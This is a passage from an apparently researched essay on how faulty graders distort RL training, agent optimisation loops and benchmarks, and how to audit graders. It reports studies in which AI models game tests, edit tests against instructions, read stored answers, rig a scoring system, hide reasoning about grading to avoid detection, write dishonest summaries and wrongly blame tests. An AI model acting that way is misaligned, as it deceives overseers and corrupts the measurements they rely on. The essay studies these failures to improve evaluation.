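| Anything in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

On the higher baseline, the format reward adds nothing, as one would expect if it taught only the format. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a better evaluation might also have raised the trained models' scores, as a reader objected in the comments on the essay. Chandak and colleagues agreed that the models should be evaluated the same way before and after training, and said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released.

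Lyu later made this comparison for a different set of models, whose developers had released the versions before and after training on mathematics. The study tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. It included the earlier example, in which most of a 30.6-point gain on a science test disappeared with a second extractor. Across the four pairs, extractors copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points. An extractor that read both boxed and unboxed answers showed a gain of 4.0 on the same outputs, so 82 percent of the apparent improvement came from a change of format. The share was 77 percent when two language models read a sample of the responses.

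The result depends heavily on the extractor and the model. On the outputs that gave the 30.6-point gain, another public extractor that also searched the text for letters gave a gain of 1.0 points, and a third gave a loss of 1.8. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained with a different recipe, only 2 percent of the gain came from format. The base model in that pair already put its answers in a box when asked, so it had little formatting left to learn. Lyu did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82 percent is not a guide to how far to discount a published gain.

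In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained small models on grade-school arithmetic and graded them with a strict program that read only the number after four hash signs. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 11.1 to 75.4 percent. Two people then judged a sample of the answers, and their labels suggest that true accuracy rose by only about 2 to 5 points. The sample was small, so the uncertainty range is wide and includes zero, but the strict score overstated the gain by at least 34 points. Much of the apparent gain did not require training, since rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's score from 11.1 to 54.4 percent.

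But formatting doesn't account for all of the improvement. For OLMo-2 7B, Chang and colleagues measured a gain of about 20 points with the strict program and 3.5 to 4.4 points with a more flexible checker, consistently over three training runs. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that models mainly learn the answer format in the first 15 steps of training, which leaves hundreds of steps for other improvements. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding models for confidence generally produced better results than rewarding them for format alone.

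Formatting can't fully explain the gains from spurious rewards either, because random rewards raised the score more than a reward for using the box did. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code as it reasons, although it can't run the code. Before training, 61 percent of answers with code were right, compared with 28 percent of those without it. Training with spurious rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 percent.

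The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* traces this to clipping in GRPO, which can strengthen behaviours that are already common even when the rewards carry no information. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw the same bias in a much simpler problem, where GRPO had to choose between two equally good options and came to favour whichever was more likely at the start.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead suggests that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the problems, while a Llama model completed about 4 percent. Random rewards did not help on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation, arguing that the bias is too small and that other model families can improve too. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

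Whichever explanation is right, a Qwen model's rising score on an old test is poor evidence that the checker was accurate. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, spurious rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen.

The reference answer can matter little in training, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. One problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score as training on 1,209 problems. Another, about wind pressure on a sail, raised the score by at least 30 points, although its stored answer was 12.8 and the correct value rounds to 12.7. The reward therefore favoured the less accurate answer,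 which the model gave in only 6 percent of its attempts before training, compared with 58 percent for 12.7. Wang and colleagues also attribute a large part of the improvement from ordinary training to format correction. The score rose by 27.4 points even when they gave no reward for answers and used only a term that encouraged more varied output.

Learning one format can also make a model worse at using another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box, then asked it to put them after four hash signs. The untrained model had followed that request 95 percent of the time. The rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs, where nearly all the responses that ignored the request used a box, and rose slightly in the fifth. A grader that requires the hash signs would reject correct answers in boxes, so learning one test's format can lower a model's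 score on another.

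## What agents and optimisation loops do when the grader is wrong

A faulty grader can also change a system without changing its model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves, including agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory files and skill libraries while in use. An optimisation loop automates this rewriting. It runs the system, scores the results, has a language model propose a change, and keeps the change if the score does not fall. With a faulty grader, such a loop can delete a correct instruction in one step, whereas training on faulty rewards shifts a model's habits over many small updates.

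Suppose an agent writes a report on a town's water supply, and a program awards one point for each of ten required phrases. The first draft scores 8. It lacks "leakage rate" because the agent forgot a figure that the brief requested. It also lacks "water use fell", but the meter readings show that use rose. An honest report written without regard to the check can score at most 9. The agent could respond in four ways:

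| Response | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep revising sound work | Adds the leakage rate, then rewrites correct paragraphs over and over in search of the last point | 9 or lower |
| Reshape the work to satisfy the check | Adds the leakage rate and the sentence "It would be wrong to say that water use fell" | 10 |
| Stop and report the suspected fault | Adds the leakage rate and tells the user that the last phrase contradicts the readings | 9 |
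| Wrongly blame the grader and stop too early | Decides that the phrase list is unreliable and hands in the first draft | 8 |

The agent that added a sentence only to satisfy the grading program gets the highest score, so an optimisation loop that keeps whatever raises the score will favour that response. The agent that blames the grader for both missing points is right about one of them, but its report does lack the leakage rate.

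### Damage to correct work

An agent that keeps revising sound work may break it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 tasks in which an agent receives a false complaint about correct work. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault. The workspace contains the ticket that approved the setting, but the facts that would settle the matter are on a provider's dashboard that the agent can't open. The agent should leave the setting alone and ask for evidence. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of events, which for this task were 60 secure connections to the site, and checked whether any failed.

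In a test of 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the model damaged the work ranged from 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7 percent of its runs, and in more than half of those it did so after identifying the evidence that supported the work.

Like these complaints, a low score includes no remedy, but it probably puts less pressure on an agent than a manager does, so the rates may not carry over. The damage rate for two models fell from 41.9 to 13.2 percent when written instructions required new, checkable evidence before the agent undid any verified work. However, every complaint in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored them all would have had a perfect result. The experiment therefore can't show how often this rule would make an agent dismiss a justified complaint.

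### An optimiser that removed correct tax rules

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. In the compliance tests, human reviewers had decided whether each contract clause broke the rules. A program converted their decisions into labels by searching the records for a certain string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

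One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, and the LLM judge, following the label, counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser treated the correct report as an error and removed the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

This was a benchmark error, since the judge applied a wrong label faithfully. A comparison of scores could not have caught it. Wahi's loop keeps a change p to a prompt S only if the pass rate R on the training cases does not fall:

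R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

Because the label is inverted, deleting the tax rules satisfies this condition. Testing the change on separate cases would reveal the damage only if those cases were labelled correctly.

### The case for fixed checks

Wahi nevertheless argues that fixed rules should make the final decision in such loops and that an LLM judge should only advise, because the judge's verdict depends on wording and an optimiser can find the wording that passes. In one test, the optimiser found that the judge was more likely to pass explanations containing certain keywords, so it made the agent begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent had become no better at identifying defects.

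Four rounds of changes to the judge's scoring guide did not raise its exact agreement with the reference scores, which stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 percent on 54 collections of code. Agreement rose to 51.9 percent when the judge had to write its explanation before its score. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than advising it. The evidence for this is thin, because the judge matched the reference score on only three more collections than in the first round, and a tuned model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

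The fixed checks cap the size of each change, reject instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still specifies the agreed output format. A change that fails any of these checks is rejected even if the judge approves it. Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals by fixed rules of this kind over about 50 iterations. Six followed a drop in the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

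Wahi also found that a grader ceiling can expose cheating. One of 47 contract cases had a faulty reference answer that required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation, so an honest agent could pass at most 46. When agents passed all 47, the perfect score revealed that they had read the stored answers in files left over from earlier runs. In a clean environment without tools, the score was 68.1 percent. Wahi now plants impossible cases in tests and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating.

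This defence of fixed rules seems to contradict the many cases in which rules were the weak part of the grading, and there are more in Wahi's own records. To check whether an agent had quoted the right passage, a program counted the distinct words that appeared in both the quotation and the reference passage, then divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A quotation needed a score of at least 0.5 to pass. If the reference passage has 40 distinct words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the score is 0.45 and the correct quotation fails.

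In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output then contained no ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for every one. Human ratings happened to average close to 3, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The loop selected the placeholder as the best version, and a person noticed the mistake.

The two views conflict less than they appear to, because most of Wahi's fixed checks apply to a proposed change rather than to the correctness of an answer. A program can reliably count edits or test whether a prompt still parses. It is much worse at recognising a correct explanation in unfamiliar words, and Wahi still uses LLM judges for that.

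### A robot that followed its evaluator's mistakes

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a longer experiment, in which the loop had to learn about the physical world through a faulty evaluator. It ran for 123 rounds on a simulated kitchen robot. Coding agents wrote the robot's skills and installed other models for it, while people could repair only the harness, including its evaluators, tests and memory. The robot never completed its main task, which was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

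One evaluator judged whether an object was within reach by drawing a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent's skill for approaching objects learned to park the robot with the object exactly at the sphere's edge. Hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimetre of the limit, and from there the arm couldn't reach far enough to grasp the object. Wang does not regard this as deliberate cheating, because the agent did what the evaluator rewarded. Another evaluator at first failed to match the word "refrigerator" with "fridge", and it accepted the front lip of a lower shelf as the top shelf.

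A wrong diagnosis misled the agent as much as a wrong verdict. The jars were outside the robot's view at the start, but the evaluator did not report this at first, so the agent kept trying to get better at choosing among similar-looking objects. After people corrected the evaluator, the agent asked for a model that selects new viewpoints, found a bug in the one it received, and built a working search skill.

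The tests for accepting changes wrongly rejected some and wrongly accepted others. One test required a new skill to fix at least 60 percent of the recorded failures of a given kind. Most kinds had only one or two recorded failures, so a skill that fixed one of two was rejected. About two dozen other changes passed because they worked on the same failures the agent had studied, which is little evidence that they would work on new scenes.

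The loop's memory also discouraged the agent from trying good ideas. The agent could request research into a missing capability by writing a file to either of two locations. For much of the run, the software treated requests in one of these as robot code, tested them, and recorded them as failed attempts because they did not move the robot. The agent kept asking for a better model for finding regions such as the top shelf, but nobody researched it. The agent eventually stopped asking because its history made it look as if the request was already on file.

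To fix this, Wang gave each idea in the memory one of five labels: tested and rejected, untestable, failed because of infrastructure, pending, or never run. Only "tested and rejected" now counts against an idea. In the water report, a similar record would distinguish a paragraph that lost points from one that the grader never read because the file failed to upload.

Agents that declined to change a skill were often right. Their explanations identified real faults in the harness, such as a replay program that misnumbered steps. But whether they declined also depended on how people described the tests. After people added a paragraph warning that the tests would reject narrow repairs, the agents declined every task for two rounds. With a different paragraph, which explained that later attempts could build on rejected ones, nearly every attempt produced a real edit. This was one long run without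 a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

People made 113 repairs to the harness, about twice the number of skill changes the loop accepted, but these did not fix the main task. In the last twenty rounds, the robot failed in three of four fridge scenes because it could not identify the top shelf. Its image models could find shelves but did not represent "top", and the agent kept adding geometric rules to try to compensate. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, found the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agent had been repairing the wrong kind of model, so a more accurate grader alone would not have helped.

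### What a plateau can mean

A score that stops rising may therefore have several causes. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that checks for a missed weakness before it treats a capability as exhausted. This loop retrains a model, unlike the loops of Wahi and Wang, but a loop that edits prompts could detect a plateau in much the same way.

The loop first divides each change in the score by the amount of training data added, which gives the marginal return g. It then smooths this figure so that one lucky or unlucky round has less effect:

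smoothed return = α × g + (1 − α) × previous smoothed return

The loop declares a plateau when the last w smoothed returns are all below a threshold ε. In an invented example, α = 0.5, w = 3, ε = 0.1 and the current smoothed return is 0.6. If the score then stops changing, the next smoothed returns are 0.3, 0.15, 0.075, 0.0375 and 0.019. The loop declares a plateau only after the fifth round without progress, when three values in a row are below 0.1.

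At that point, the loop keeps the original benchmark as its goal but changes the evidence it uses to choose the next step. It first breaks the existing results into finer groups, which needs no new test data. In one case, this revealed that examples in the wrong format had taught the model to write answers so long that the software cut them off. If the finer groups reveal nothing useful, the loop adds harder questions of the same kind, and after that a related benchmark. Each change starts a new record of returns, so the loop never compares scores from different sets of evidence.

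On eight benchmarks, each with its own training run, the average score was 66.4 when the loop could observe only the original benchmark and 73.7 when it could change what it observed. Both versions of the loop started from the same data and added similar amounts. Each run's score comes from the model version that did best on the benchmark guiding the training, so both averages are probably somewhat high. But the method also raised the average on a separate set of seven tasks by 6.6 to 6.9 points.

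The loop can't change the grader, though, because its designers fixed the benchmark and the evaluator to stop the system from improving its score by changing its own test. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the loop will treat a grader ceiling as one more weakness to train away. In the water report, a finer breakdown would show that "water use fell" was always missing. The loop would then look for examples that taught the model to write the phrase, even though a person who checked the meter readings would question it.

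### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured, in a controlled experiment, how often models reshape their work when they can't pass honestly. The researchers altered the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In one example, the correct count is 2 but the altered test expects 3. In another version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The models could see the tests but were told to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so the highest honest score was zero.

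GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected result was wrong, and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9 percent of the simpler programming problems with one wrong result. Some models edited the tests although they were told not to, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. More capable models generally gamed the tests more often, although newer Claude models did so less than an older one.

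The wording of the instructions greatly affected results on the simple problems. GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the contradictory tests with a loose prompt, but 1 percent when instructed to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the task. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, strict wording reduced the pass rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

Letting models leave the task helped more there. Even under the strict prompt, a model that failed a test normally received feedback and had to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and OpenAI o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

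The option to flag could also encourage a model to give up on sound tasks. Since a flag ended the run, each false alarm would have lowered the score on the original, unaltered benchmark. The drop was fairly small, which suggests that false alarms were uncommon. The drop is only a rough guide, because some of the original SWE-bench tests are also faulty, and flagging those would have been justified.

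These models are now old. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 newer combinations of models and harnesses on small coding tasks, including some in which the test and the code disagreed. In 12 runs, most of them never took a shortcut while reporting the job as done. OpenAI's and Google's coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, each did so twice. Because the tasks were small, these results do not show that the problem has disappeared from larger projects, where Zhong and colleagues found most of it.

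### Models that reason about graders

A model can better tailor its work to a grader if it works out how the grader operates. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found that as o3's training progressed, the model's written reasoning contained more about how a task would be scored, what hidden tests might check and whether anyone was monitoring it. On an impossible programming task, such reasoning appeared in 62.1 percent of samples late in this training and in 58.3 percent after OpenAI had finished preparing the model for release.

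In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, the same comparison showed reasoning about the grader falling from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and the model falsified far fewer records. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing about it. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

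A model's written reasoning can thus leave out part of what it takes into account. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report that accompanies the new model, Anthropic describes the model's rate of reasoning about being graded as significant and notes that the model does not always put this reasoning into words. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card, about 24 percent of training runs in coding environments with an easily exploited grader showed hidden awareness of grading. In 6 percent, that awareness was actively exploitative.

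An agent must reason about its grader before it can report that a required phrase contradicts the data, so such reasoning is not a fault in itself. Whether the agent is at fault depends on what it does next, and the newer models differ in this. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in which the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect scores. In another case, the model passed over a near-perfect but obviously dishonest result and submitted a less suspicious one, and its reasoning mentioned avoiding detection.

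Models' reporting of their own work has improved in at least one respect. According to Digital Applied, when asked to describe a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also asks its models for their views on the document that sets out their intended values. One passage in that document permits unintended strategies in faulty training environments, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was far more likely than any other model to edit it.

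### Blaming a test without checking it

No published study appears to measure how often agents wrongly blame a grader. The nearest evidence concerns tests that agents ran themselves. *FeatureArc* (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages and graded each stage with hidden tests. In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran before stopping had failed. In 321 of these (87 percent), the agent described the failure as unrelated to its work or older than it. Agents could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but did so in only 23 of the 321.

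The study does not report how many of these excuses were false, but at least 48 percent of them accompanied faulty work. The work passed the hidden tests in 45.2 percent of the 367 stages, or about 166, so even if the agents had made excuses in all of those, the other 155 excuses would have come from stages that failed. Some of these may still have been true, because a stage can fail the hidden tests for one reason while an old, unrelated test fails for another.

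An agent might also blame the grader because its own tests pass. In *FeatureArc*, this would have been a poor reason, since only 52.7 percent of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. One researcher examined 60 cases in which the agent had tried to test every requirement and its tests passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the first hidden check that failed was based on the written requirements or the existing code.

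Agents also submit work without resolving a failure they have seen. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 misses by coding agents. In at least 43, the agent had seen the result of a test that later counted against it in the grading, and by its own last account, that test was still failing. The count does not separate agents that distrusted the test from those that overlooked the result or gave up.

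Agents can even raise their scores by claiming that the grader is wrong. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve published scientific models and saw serious manipulation of the evaluation in 5 of 12 pilot tasks. The manipulation included claiming that the official metric was incorrect and inventing a new one. Some complaints may have had a basis, because the published code often did not clearly define the metric. The researchers then repaired the code, kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent score the results. In the main experiment of 25 tasks, the auditors found no manipulation in any run.

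## How to tell a grader's limit from a real error

When an agent and its grader disagree, either may be wrong, and the score can't show which. In the main cases so far, reviewers rechecked the answers or the tasks, but did not all use the same kind of evidence.

| Case | Type of grader | Who reviewed | What they reviewed | Main cause of lost points there | Direction of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
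| AusClinBench | Exact match on form fields | The doctor who wrote the questions | Questions behind most repeated failures | Different wording | Up 0.3 to 4.8 points |
| LAMBDA | Last number in the output | One annotator | All 153 answers | Wrong answers (81), then grading errors (53) | Up from 12 to 47% |
| CORE-Bench | Number ranges and exact match | The benchmark's developers | Disputed failures | Ranges with no width, ambiguous questions | Up from 78 to 95% |
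| Six physics benchmarks | Rules or an LLM judge | Physicists | Persistent failures on four, most or all questions on two | Flawed questions and reference answers | Up |
| SWE-bench Verified | Hidden unit tests | At least six engineers per task | 138 tasks that one model often failed | Tests that require unstated details | No corrected score |
| SWE-bench Pro | Hidden unit tests | AI agents with a researcher, and separately five engineers | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | Overly strict tests and faulty prompts | No corrected score |
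| WebArena-Lite | Mostly string checks | Usually one person per run | Every recorded failure | Model errors (90%) | Up 5.5 to 8.5 points |
| Mathematics training data | Rules | Two language models | 226,000 rejected answers | Wrong answers (61.5%) | 38.5% of rejections overturned |

Every correction raised the score, partly because most reviews focused on answers the graders had marked wrong. Only LAMBDA's annotator judged every answer, and found none that the graders had wrongly accepted.

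The type of grader doesn't reliably show whether a failure is the grader's fault or the model's. Fixed rules caused most of the recorded failures on two physics benchmarks, but on WebArena-Lite, where most of the grading uses string checks, nine in ten failures were real errors by the model. An evaluator therefore has to test for the cause, and it makes sense to start with the test that needs no model.

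### Test the grader alone

The evaluator runs the grader on inputs whose correct verdicts are known: the reference solution, equivalent rewrites of it, wrong answers and an empty answer.

The reference solution should always pass, but sometimes it fails. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a task whose answer is an amount of tax in LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. The scoring formula rejects every integer when the reference answer is zero, as it is for 4 of the 96 questions, so a perfect system could score at most 95.8 percent. The same program deletes decimal points before it reads the number, so 1500.50 becomes 150050. For agents, Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that carries out the known solution from start to finish, which also shows whether the task is possible.

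Rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form tests whether the grader still accepts it. Gupta and Joshi cite the largest such test, by Xin, who made up to 43 changes to each of 4,990 reference answers to mathematics problems, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Some of the changes preserve the meaning by construction, so any rejection is known to be false without anyone judging the new version. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these equivalent rewrites.

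| Checker | Equivalent rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Exact, then numeric, then symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

Xin scored each of the four checkers only on the forms it is supposed to handle, so the rewrites were not quite the same for all four. But the gap is just as wide on identical material. Three of them received the same 15,704 changes of spacing and punctuation and rejected 4.4, 37.2 and 50.0 percent. The two settings of Math-Verify, a single software library, gave different results for half of all pairs, so an evaluator who reports only the library's name omits a setting that can change the score. The range depends somewhat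 on the choice of answers, and it narrows to between 57.5 and 88.3 percent without the 2,000 answers, out of 4,990, that Xin made up.

The last column counts crashes separately from rejections because they need different repairs. The three-stage checker accepted every rewrite it managed to judge, so its problem is in reading the answers. Counting crashes as rejections would also inflate a checker's score on wrong answers, since a checker that crashed on all of them would get a perfect score.

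These percentages aren't false-rejection rates for real use, because models add a stray full stop less often than Xin did. Xin also doesn't estimate the effect on any model's score. The test is good for finding faults in a grader, but correcting a score requires real responses from models.

Known wrong answers should be near misses. The three-stage checker accepted 16 percent of Xin's off-by-one answers, all of them at 10,000 or above, so a test that used only numbers below 10,000 would have missed the problem. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a more varied set for checking scientific computations: wrong units, values just past a limit, fields that contradict each other, distorted shapes, and outputs stitched together from different scenarios. The audit also included valid outputs. All six false rejections involved one surface divided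 into different meshes, so the developers know what to repair.

For agents, the wrong submissions should include attempts to pass without doing the work. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, includes an attack that makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the command SLEEP but did not check whether the command had run, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in its query. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5 percent. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the password-protected archive of tests without the password, so an agent could score 100 percent by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

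A grader may treat an empty answer differently from a missing one. In ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, an empty list is the correct response to an unanswerable question. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found that the official grading program drops a question from the total if its response is missing. If a system gets 70 of 100 questions right and leaves out 20 of the 30 it would have got wrong, its score rises from 70 to 87.5 percent. Complete answer files get the same score before and after this error is fixed, so a developer who tested only complete files would not notice it.

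### Look for suspicious patterns

A grader can pass all these tests even when a reference answer is wrong, because the tests use that answer as the standard. The results may help identify which reference answers to check.

Failure in every run suggests that the model almost never solves the problem or that something blocks the correct answer. The physicists and OpenAI both used such filters to choose what to review. The task's difficulty helps separate these explanations. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a task is impossible when agents keep failing it even though it is easy, and that agents are using a shortcut when they succeed only on hard tasks. Unexpected success is also worth checking. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents kept passing one type of attack because they could reach a server that should have been closed to them. Closing it lowered success rates by 10 percent.

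Deleting every question that all models fail makes a model's score depend on which other models take the test. Epstein at first excluded from AusClinBench any question that no model had answered correctly in either condition. When 15 more models took the test, some of them answered a few of the excluded questions correctly, so those questions then counted against the ten earlier models. The earlier models' scores moved by up to about 1.4 points, although a repair to two questions accounts for part of the change.

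Another sign is that strong models agree on an answer that contradicts the reference answer. This is useful for large benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, points out how costly it is to check all of MMLU's questions by hand.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried the method in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, which differed from the stored answer. The researchers could resolve 63 of these cases. The stored answer was wrong in all 63, and the models' choice was right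 in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. One question was about buying a Chinese-made entertainment system. The stored answer was that both US net exports and GDP would fall. The models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same, which is the standard textbook result.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an earlier expert review, had already found 34 of the 63 errors, which leaves 29 new ones. The errors it found ranged from a copying slip, where the source gives B and MMLU has C, to questions with missing context. The method misses many errors, since the twelve models unanimously rejected only 34 of the 85 keys that the review had corrected, or 40 percent. If they catch the same share of all wrong keys, the 5,406 questions contain about 158, or 3 percent. The true number is probably higher, because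 experts and models both find obvious errors more easily.

On MMLU, a unanimous answer that contradicted the key was almost proof that the key was wrong, because strong models rarely make the same mistake on that test. They often do on harder tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. On three of them, between 13 and 22 percent of unanimous answers contradicted the key. On the hardest, MedXpertQA, 29 percent of questions got a unanimous answer and 79 percent of those answers contradicted the key, so the method would flag about 23 percent of the test. If MedXpertQA had the same share of wrong keys as MMLU seems to have, and the models caught 40 percent of them, those would make up 1.2 percent of the questions, or about one in twenty of those flagged.

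On an AusClinBench question about a vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models contradicted the key when they answered without the source, and 25 of them gave the same older Australian rule. The key was right, and all 28 models agreed with it when the prompt included the current rule. Most models also contradicted the key on the rheumatic fever question, but that key was out of date. Epstein had to look up the current guideline to tell the two cases apart, because counting how many models disagreed with the key could not have done so.

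Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge based on Google's Gemma and one based on Alibaba's Qwen made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes. The models should also answer separately. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports one comparison in which discussion between models raised the share of unanimous votes from 72 to 95 percent, while the accuracy of the unanimous answers fell from 80 to 73 percent.

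The same paper shows how an evaluator can handle suspect questions when there is no time to review them. Its researchers flagged 192 of 11,094 medical questions on which at least 90 percent of the models' answers agreed on an option other than the key. They repeated the analysis without those questions, and no result changed direction. If a conclusion depends on the flagged questions, a person has to review them before anyone relies on that conclusion.

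### Judge the question and the key before the verdict

A reviewer who knows that the grader failed an answer will look for a reason to defend or overturn the failure. Reviewing in a set order can reduce this bias. The reviewer first reads the question alone and decides whether it has only one correct answer, then checks the reference answer against a source or works it out afresh, and only then compares the model's response with the reference answer. The grader's verdict and the model's name stay hidden until the reviewer has written down a judgement.

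In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists followed the first part of this order, judging the question and the reference answer before the response. On four of the benchmarks, though, they reviewed only answers the grader had rejected, so they already knew its verdict. The verdict can be hidden only if the cases also include answers the grader accepted.

In the audit of scientific computations, two annotators judged each output separately, without knowing whether it had been deliberately spoiled or what the checker had decided. A third step settled their disagreements. WebArena-Verified used a similar check on its tasks. As Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes it, one person labelled the tasks for each website and a second relabelled all of them without seeing the first set. Their agreement was 0.83 on a scale called Cohen's kappa:

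κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which two people agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when most cases are fine. If two reviewers each mark a random 90 percent of questions as fine, they will agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. WebArena-Verified's 0.83 is much higher, but it measures agreement on whether tasks were ambiguous, not on whether an agent succeeded.

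AI can speed up a review, as it did for the physicists, who received a preliminary AI review with each question. It's safer for reviewers to read the AI's review after forming their own view. Caban had three language models classify 55 papers and quote the sentence behind each decision, and between 8 and 10 percent of the quotations did not appear in the paper. A reviewer who accepted such a quotation without checking the source could overturn a correct verdict or uphold a wrong one because of invented evidence.

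### Sample accepted answers too

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and the grader accepts 160, a score of 80 percent. Reviewers read all 40 rejected answers and find that 22 are correct. If they don't also check the accepted answers, the corrected score is (160 + 22) / 200, or 91 percent.

They then draw 40 of the accepted answers at random and find that 2 are wrong. At that rate, 8 of the 160 accepted answers are wrong and 152 are correct:

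| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (estimated from 40) | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Rejected (all reviewed) | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The corrected score is now 174 / 200, or 87 percent. Reading only the failures had added four points too many.

A sample of 40 leaves the corrected score quite uncertain. With 2 wrong answers in 40, the 95 percent range (the Wilson interval) for the share of wrong answers among all 160 accepted answers is 1.4 to 16.5 percent, or about 2 to 26 answers. The corrected score could therefore be anywhere from about 78 to 90 percent, which excludes the 91 percent from the one-sided review. Doubling the sample, with the same share of errors, would narrow the range to about 81 to 89 percent. Reading all 160 would remove the sampling error and leave only the reviewers' own mistakes.

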